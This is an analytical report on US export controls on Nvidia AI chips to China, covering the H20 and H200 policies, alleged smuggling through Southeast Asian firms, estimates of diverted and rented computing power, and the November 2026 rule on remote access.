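The B300 has 25 times the H20's TPP but only twice its memory bandwidth. The B300's TPP is based on its speed on 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips such as the H20 cannot multiply directly. Based on 8-bit numbers, its TPP would be about 40,000.

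Memory bandwidth matters because a chip has to read every parameter the model uses each time it produces a token. If a dense model has 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, an H20 can read the whole model 57 times a second, so it can produce at most 57 tokens a second for a single attempt at a task. An H100 can produce 48. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion per token. If arithmetic were the only limit, the H20 could produce over 2,000 tokens a second and the H100 14,000. Both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading from memory, and the H20 is faster by about a fifth. *The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also says that the H20 runs models 20 per cent faster than the H100.

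In practice, developers process many attempts together, so the chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch. In this example the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous attempts and the H100 at nearly 300, so the H100 is much faster with large batches. Long attempts favour the H20 again, because each has its own KV cache of earlier results, which the chip must read for every new token. When the caches are large, few attempts fit in memory at once. Designs with smaller caches, like DeepSeek's, allow larger batches and make arithmetic speed more important. The H20's advantage of a fifth is therefore about the largest it can have.

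Total processing performance (TPP) greatly understates the H20's value for training agents. A laboratory can use H20s to generate a model's attempts at tasks, which is a large part of the cost of RL, and keep its faster chips for updating the model. The H20 was also cheap. Epoch AI estimates that its average price in 2024 was about $12,200, compared with $28,200 for an H100 or H200, so H20s provided nearly three times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as H100s.

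### How many H20s China bought

Nvidia does not publish unit sales of the H20, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue. It attributes $13.3 billion of Nvidia's computing revenue between February 2024 and January 2025 to the H20, about 13 per cent of the $102.3 billion total. The H20 brought in another $4.6 billion in spring 2025, for a total of about $18 billion, or about 1.5 million chips at Epoch AI's estimated prices.

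These chips equal only about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but almost 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is the better guide to how much they add to China's pretraining capacity, and memory bandwidth to how many long agent attempts they could run at once. Any count of Chinese computing power in H100e therefore leaves out most of what the H20s contribute to RL.

### Washington stops the H20 and Beijing turns it away

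By early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. IFP argued that Washington could block the order without a new rule, because existing rules barred the chip from Chinese supercomputers. A data centre with more than about 2,700 H20s legally counted as a supercomputer, so the buyers would have had to spread the order over some 500 sites. IFP also calculated that Tencent had probably exceeded that limit already, since training its Hunyuan-Large model on a smaller cluster would have taken at least four months.

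In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*, officials cited the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth and its possible use in supercomputers. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on stock it could no longer sell. In ChinaTalk's view, the ban gave Chinese companies more reason to buy smuggled chips.

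The ban lasted three months. On 15 July Nvidia announced that Washington would let sales resume, and AMD, its main American rival in graphics processors, announced the same for its MI308, according to Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*. But in August Nvidia left the H20 out of its sales forecast because of "geopolitical issues", though it thought it could sell up to $5 billion worth in a quarter if those issues eased (Fortune, 2025). Instead, Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and of another reduced Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, with the stated aim of promoting Chinese alternatives.

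Almost all of China's H20s therefore arrived before April 2025, while Nvidia could still sell them without a licence. If Washington wanted to limit agent training, its main mistake with this chip was writing a 2023 rule that ignored memory. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the thresholds, or controlling every data-centre chip packaged with the kind of memory that exporters may not sell to China on its own.

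### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200, weeks after refusing to allow the B30A, a Blackwell chip with half the B300's performance. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. It is therefore good at running agents, like the H20, but also at pretraining, where the H20 is weak.

The legal change came in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits leave room for the H200 and exclude the B300. The main conditions are these:

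- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States to confirm the chips' performance.
- The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, and the applicant must list remote users based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
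- The sale must comply with existing restrictions on military users and uses.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must first bring the chips to America, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in another country still faces a presumption of denial. The conditions protect American supply and are meant to keep the chips from military users, but they do not cover how a buyer trains its models or tests them for safety.

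The cap of one half has the largest effect on the total number of chips allowed. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s or equivalent chips. The post expresses doubt that BIS has the staff or the legal reach inside China to enforce all the conditions.

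### What reached China

Deliveries were slow. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Yet in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). American officials do not seem to have been the main obstacle. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

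Beijing was restricting purchases of the chips. In July Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for running models. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that many went to Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them.

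In early November two people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia disclosed that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, and that it had stopped shipping them. Interim chief executive Colette Kress, who took over when Jensen Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

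These figures are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI estimates that a Hopper chip cost about $25,600 in 2025. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 94,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost about $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sales, or the anonymous sources may have been wrong about the number. Nvidia's revenue is the firmer evidence, and it suggests that China had bought roughly 100,000 H100e under the new policy by late October. That is less than half the computing power the H20s had provided, and some of those chips may not have reached the mainland.

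### The case for selling and the case against

For years, Huang argued for selling chips to China. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching to another company's chips takes time and introduces new bugs. As long as Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they have little reason to switch, and Huawei earns less money to improve its products. Continued sales also let Washington threaten to cut them off. If it bans sales, Chinese companies have to build their own chips and software, and may eventually compete with American companies around the world. In April 2026 Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

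Market figures give this some support. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, the research firm IDC puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 55 per cent, down from the 95 per cent Nvidia says it had before the controls. Huawei has about a fifth. CUDA's advantage is also real. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

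Opponents reply that the argument assumes each Nvidia chip replaces a Chinese one. China cannot make enough chips to meet its own demand, so imported chips add to its total supply. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) also points out that Beijing can guarantee Huawei customers by telling companies what to buy, whatever Washington sells. On this view, the United States would supply the one input China lacks and get little in return.

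Before the January rule, the Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, more than three times what the cap is thought to allow. Those chips would provide three million H100e, over 13 times as much as all the H20s and more than China could otherwise expect to make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Split equally among four Chinese companies, they would give each 750,000 chips, nearly three times as many as the world's largest data centre then held.

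IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China would. Unlimited H200 sales would lower that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7, depending on how many chips China bought and how well American companies could use 4-bit arithmetic. A training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 per cent more than an equally fast one of B300s, but IFP expected the Chinese government to help pay the difference. The H200 costs about the same as the B300 per unit of memory bandwidth, which matters most for running agents.

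The claim that every chip sold to China means one fewer for America is weaker for existing stocks of H200s than for new ones. IFP later found only weak public evidence that selling existing stocks would take supply from American buyers, but making new H200s requires much of the same memory and packaging capacity as making Blackwell chips.

The threat to cut off a dependent buyer is also weaker than it sounds, at least as a way to limit agents, because chips already delivered keep working, typically for three to six years by Epoch AI's estimate. A cut-off would hurt mainly because the compute used for frontier training keeps growing, so a fixed stock of chips falls further behind each year.

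### Why Beijing held back

The Council on Foreign Relations thought China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington's approval of the H200 a few months later fits that explanation, but Beijing then restricted the H200 too, perhaps to hold out for Blackwell chips. Beijing's reported instruction to use American chips for training and Chinese ones for running models looks more like industrial policy, since it allows American chips where Chinese ones are weakest and reserves the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors.

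Chinese officials appear to agree with Huang that buying American chips creates dependence, so they limit the purchases. This weakens Nvidia's case for selling, because sales cannot keep a country dependent if its government blocks them. Beijing also continued to support Chinese chipmakers after Washington relaxed its rules.

The opponents were right about how badly Chinese companies want computing power. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. But the large shipments of H200s that opponents feared had not arrived by November 2026, mainly because of a decision that Beijing could reverse at any time. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they have nearly three times the arithmetic power of all China's H20s and could enter the mainland as soon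 as Beijing agreed.

Companies that could not get enough chips through approved channels turned to middlemen. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. Sellers were asking over 20 million yuan for servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington had not allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

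## The Supermicro and Megaspeed smuggling allegations

Middlemen get banned chips through diversion, in which a company outside China buys them legally and someone sends them on to a buyer who could not lawfully receive them. In the two largest alleged cases, firms in Southeast Asia bought about $7 billion of Nvidia hardware in total. No court has ruled on either case, and the companies involved dispute how much of the hardware, if any, reached China.

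### Supermicro

Supermicro is a Silicon Valley company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. On 19 March 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company in 1993 (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors charged Liaw, along with a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office and an outside broker, with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence.

In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the two Supermicro men told a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025, and allegedly had most of them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. The only value prosecutors give for these shipments is at least $510 million, for the weeks from late April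 to mid-May 2025, just after the H20 ban.

The defendants allegedly deceived auditors with thousands of non-working replica servers. They allegedly set these out in a warehouse for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The Taiwan manager is a fugitive, and all three defendants are presumed innocent. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which put the two defendants it employs on leave, according to Converge Digest.

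A simple check of Thailand's data centre capacity might have raised doubts about the orders. The policy researcher Erich Grunewald writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that Company-1 is reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. He calculates that $2.5 billion worth of servers would need over 100 megawatts of capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

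Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, half of them Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. Together they equal 141,000 H100e, at about $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the $510 million worth allegedly sent in a few weeks would equal 29,000 H100e. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, a single cluster of that size would need seven weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models. If the allegation is true and one laboratory got all the servers, a few weeks of smuggling supplied enough chips for a training run close to the frontier.

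### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company, founded in 2023, that rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and Indonesia. Its customers include Alibaba, which could generally use the chips lawfully as long as they stayed outside China. Bloomberg found from customs records that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites in late 2025 at the US government's request and counted about 86,000 chips.

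The other 50,000 seem to have been mostly banned Blackwell chips. Blackwells made up more than half of the imports, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand of them in the data centres, according to a summary of Bloomberg's findings by Crypto News Navigator.

Nvidia's answers have changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said additional warehouses held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them, and Jensen Huang said it had "counted every one".

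Later reporting makes these answers harder to accept. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia told Washington it had visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia had also given US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed, which Bloomberg found was 50,000 too low. Inspectors relying on that count could have found every listed chip in place and still missed the rest. Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet Malaysian trade records list 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips arriving for Megaspeed that November.

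Megaspeed denies smuggling. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The ministry has since contradicted this, saying that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate and was working with customs officers to find out whether they had re-exported any chips, AsiaOne reported in *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to Cheong's *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026). The US Justice Department has taken over an investigation that the Commerce Department began in late 2024.

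Chips that inspectors cannot find may be in China, but they could also be in storage or with a buyer elsewhere in Asia. More direct evidence came on 27 November 2026, when Bloomberg reported that a rack of GB300s had been running in a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Bloomberg traced the rack to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte (Bonifacic, 2026, *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*). But one rack accounts for very few of the 50,000 chips. Two people who know Huang told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Nobody has established whether that is true or how many of those chips Megaspeed bought.

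### Huang's testimony to Congress

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and went on to buy about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that the chips had been diverted, and Megaspeed said it complied with the law.

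In his written statement, Huang said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He answered many questions by saying he did not know or could not recall. Curi (2026) reports in *Willful blindness* that Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" and said Huang had "recanted" his earlier view that there was little or no smuggling.

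Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he said the smuggling happens after manufacturers have built the chips into servers and sold them to companies that are not Nvidia's customers. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

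In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of any diversion. His later admission leaves little doubt that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate the total flow of smuggled chips into China. It averages two estimates, one based on alleged cases of diversion from lawful supply chains and the other on the resale market inside China. It covers 2024 and 2025 and excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

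To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed a dozen alleged cases totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so these two unproved cases make up about nine-tenths of the total. The best-established case, involving a company called Hao Global, is far smaller. It ended in a plea agreement, and Epoch AI relies on that agreement to count 1,776 chips as having reached China.

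Epoch AI then lowered the count, because allegations can be false and chips can go missing without reaching China. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, and allowed for the possibility that none of the Megaspeed chips were. It also assumed that reports are about 80 per cent accurate overall.

Next it raised the count to include undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 per cent of the total, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent (one of its notes puts the upper end at 60). It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25 per cent, and corporate fraud, about 33 per cent. Detection should be easier for chips than for drugs, because catching a regular smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of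 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A short calculation shows how much depends on the detection rate:

total diverted = detected diversion that reached China / detection rate

A total of 530,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25 per cent implies that about 130,000 H100e of the detected chips actually reached China. The total would rise to 1.3 million if the true rate were 10 per cent and fall to about 160,000 if it were 80 per cent.

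The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling controlled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise, and reporters can count them. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100. For that year, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that dealers handle about 82 per cent of smuggled chips and that users import the rest directly, which would raise the figure to about 146,000. A few very large sellers can push the real total well above this. One firm reportedly sold $400 million worth of chips in the three months after the H20 ban, so Epoch AI allowed for larger sellers in that period.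 Its resale estimate for both years combined is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging thousands of random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The median was 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is nearly three times the arithmetic power of all the H20s that Nvidia sold to China, and about a third of China's total by Epoch AI's estimate. Including the resale evidence makes the result less sensitive to the detection rate. If the two estimates were weighted equally, for simplicity, a detection rate of 10 per cent would give about 1 million H100e and a rate of 80 per cent about 430,000.

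More allegations have appeared since April. In November 2026, for example, prosecutors charged a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Adding every new case to the 660,000 would be a mistake, because the estimate already allows for then-undetected chips. New evidence of shipments from 2024 or 2025 may mean only that the detection rate is higher than it seemed.

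### Other estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. In its model, shell companies buy small batches from resellers, and cloud companies acting as fronts order large numbers directly. The researchers also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but they considered these data unreliable.

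ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025. The table gives the medians as Epoch AI compares them.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | uses CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | none | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | none | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100e, both years | none | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's total for smuggled chips is 23 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's by number of chips, but 47 per cent higher by computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more powerful chips. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, as in the Supermicro case.

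The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS, and all three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. If the reporters overestimated the number of sellers or believed dealers who exaggerated their stock, all three estimates are too high.

### Trade statistics

Customs data offer a check that does not depend on dealers or informants. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Epoch AI's Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro price of $17,700 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's total.

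*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China. It also reports that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. China lists goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

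Converting gigawatts to H100e requires assumptions about the chips and their power use. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt. At Colossus 2's ratio of 1.11 million H100e to 946 megawatts, the same power would supply nearly 1.8 million H100e.

The usual objection to trade data is that customs codes mix AI servers with ordinary ones. Tom's Hardware noted, when Taiwanese exports to Malaysia surged, that the codes alone cannot distinguish an AI server from a cheap laptop. The codes also cannot separate banned chips from the H20s that Nvidia sold lawfully before the ban. Nanos and colleagues accept that ordinary servers explain some of the gap and that import and export figures never match exactly. They reply that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia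 cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines, and that the average rose sharply in 2026.

The price is good evidence that many of these machines are AI servers, but it does not confirm the 1.5 gigawatts, which Nanos and colleagues base partly on private data. Their figure may still be consistent with Epoch AI's because it runs into 2026. They identify at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year, which would buy about 620,000 H100e if all of it were AI servers at the Supermicro price. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for the previous two years gives nearly 1.3 million, which is within the range for 1.5 gigawatts. Some of the $11 billion did not go directly to China, so this is closer to an upper limit for the trade they describe.

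### Where the chips go

A total in H100e is weak evidence of who could train a frontier model. One dealer told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Thousands of such orders would not form a single large cluster. Small batches are more useful for RL, because separate groups of chips can generate a model's attempts at tasks with little communication between the groups.

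There is some evidence that leading Chinese developers get smuggled chips. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites. The distributor had bought the servers from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. Most of these buyers have ties to China's government and defence industry. C4ADS also traced 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. The main estimates of the trade are in the billions of dollars, so outsiders can document only a small part of it by tracing individual shipments.

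The same routes may serve other states under American embargo. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that several Chinese companies run advertisements offering Russian buyers restricted Nvidia chips through warehouses in Hong Kong, and that at least one says it gets them from Malaysia. The advertisements do not prove that any chips were delivered, but a state that needs only a few hundred chips for RL on an open-weight model would not require a large smuggling operation.

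### Enforcement

BIS has little money to hire investigators. In June 2025 CNAS put BIS's annual budget at $191 million, of which about $55 million went on enforcing export controls. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from three reported cases. The White House had asked Congress to raise the agency's budget to $313 million. BIS also has to enforce controls on trade with Russia, and those controls grew after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

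American law allows prison terms and civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. If investigators caught a quarter of all smuggling and always imposed the maximum fine, smugglers would pay half the value of their shipments on average. Epoch AI notes that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, a gain of 50% to 100% before expenses. Even under these generous assumptions about enforcement, fines alone would cancel the gain only at the low end of that range. In practice, a shell company may have no assets to seize, and American authorities cannot reach the sellers in China. The risk of prison probably deters executives in the United States more than it deters brokers abroad.

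Governments in Southeast Asia have begun to help enforce the controls. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and in October 2026 it announced that it had seized servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The servers were worth $12.2 million, less than half a per cent of the gap in the trade data.

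A more systematic approach is to have the chips prove where they are. CNAS proposes that BIS require this at regular intervals as a condition of export. One method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after t seconds puts a limit on the distance d:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Each chip signs its answer with its own secret key, so a dummy server could not reply in its place. If the allegations are true, such checks could have exposed the replicas in the Supermicro case. They could also have settled the question of Megaspeed's missing chips within days.

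The method cannot locate a chip that someone has disconnected from the internet, though the chip's failure to respond is a reason to investigate. It also does little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install the software.

Nvidia now has its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, for identifying chips and their locations. Huang told the Senate that it can help detect smuggling, but that some customers and countries might not accept it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, was meant to require location checks on exported AI chips. Huang's remark suggests that these checks were still optional in December 2026. Even a compulsory check would not flag a chip that stayed in Malaysia while a Chinese company used it remotely.

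## Renting Nvidia chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not legally import. They trained some of their most advanced models on rented chips, and available estimates suggest they rented at least as much computing power as smugglers brought into China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for all but small rentals.

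### Why renting was lawful

US export law covers the movement of goods, software and technical information. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that selling computing power over a network does not fall under its export rules, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS took a similar view of software, allowing people abroad to use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it. A Malaysian company could buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a customer in Beijing because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

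BIS could have acted earlier. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that BIS could attach conditions on remote use to chip export licences but had not done so. The January 2026 policy on H200s was an exception, because it makes buyers screen their remote customers. BIS had less power over data centres inside the United States, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

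The law treated owning chips abroad differently from renting them. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 state, wherever the chips go. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so when the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance confirming that it did. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba, for example, could not receive Nvidia's best chips without a licence.

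The guidance also let "bona fide" data centre operators continue to use and service their chips until further notice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, point out that BIS did not define the term. The guidance did not restrict renting, so a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner, even though its own subsidiary could not buy those chips.

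### Who rented and how much

Tan lists several rentals that journalists uncovered. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science. The next month Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed's affiliate Speedmatrix also ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to a *New York Times* report cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

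Some of the customers had links to the Chinese state. Shenzhen University used A100s and H100s through Amazon Web Services, which became known only because Reuters reporters read Chinese procurement documents. Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security describes the case in an essay excerpted in the semiconductor newsletter *Weekly* (2026).

Single rentals like INF Tech's can do more than an argument reported by Tan suggests. The argument is that they are too small to matter much, since 2,300 chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. If INF Tech's chips have the speed of GB200s, they equal about 5,800 H100e. At 40 per cent of top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations, Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models, in about eight months. Tencent's 15,000 B200s equal roughly 35,000 H100e and could do it in six weeks.

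King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits on the amount Chinese companies rent. Companies worldwide had bought roughly 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025. Excluding chips sold to China and to companies that do not rent them out leaves about 16 million, of which American frontier laboratories use about 5 million. After examining the smaller buyers, King concluded that about 9 million H100e were available to rent, which is the most Chinese companies could have rented. The lower limit is the total of rentals reported by journalists, about 670,000 H100e.

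King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower limit, and ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, at about 1 million. Even 670,000 H100e would slightly exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, and King calculates that this amount would add over 60 per cent to the computing power China has at home. A rented cluster is also more useful for pretraining than the batches of 200 or 300 chips that one smuggler described, because it can have thousands of chips with fast links between them.

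Still, the lower figure depends on what reporters happened to find, and the upper one is more than 13 times as large. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and, as far as King knows, do not tell the US government either.

### What the rule requires

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the new rule as Washington's first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule in mid-November, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). It is an "interim final rule", so it is already in force while the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

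The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". A footnote attributes the change to an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Both terms mean the same thing, so the rule covers ordinary AI chips and models, not just systems that surpass human intelligence.

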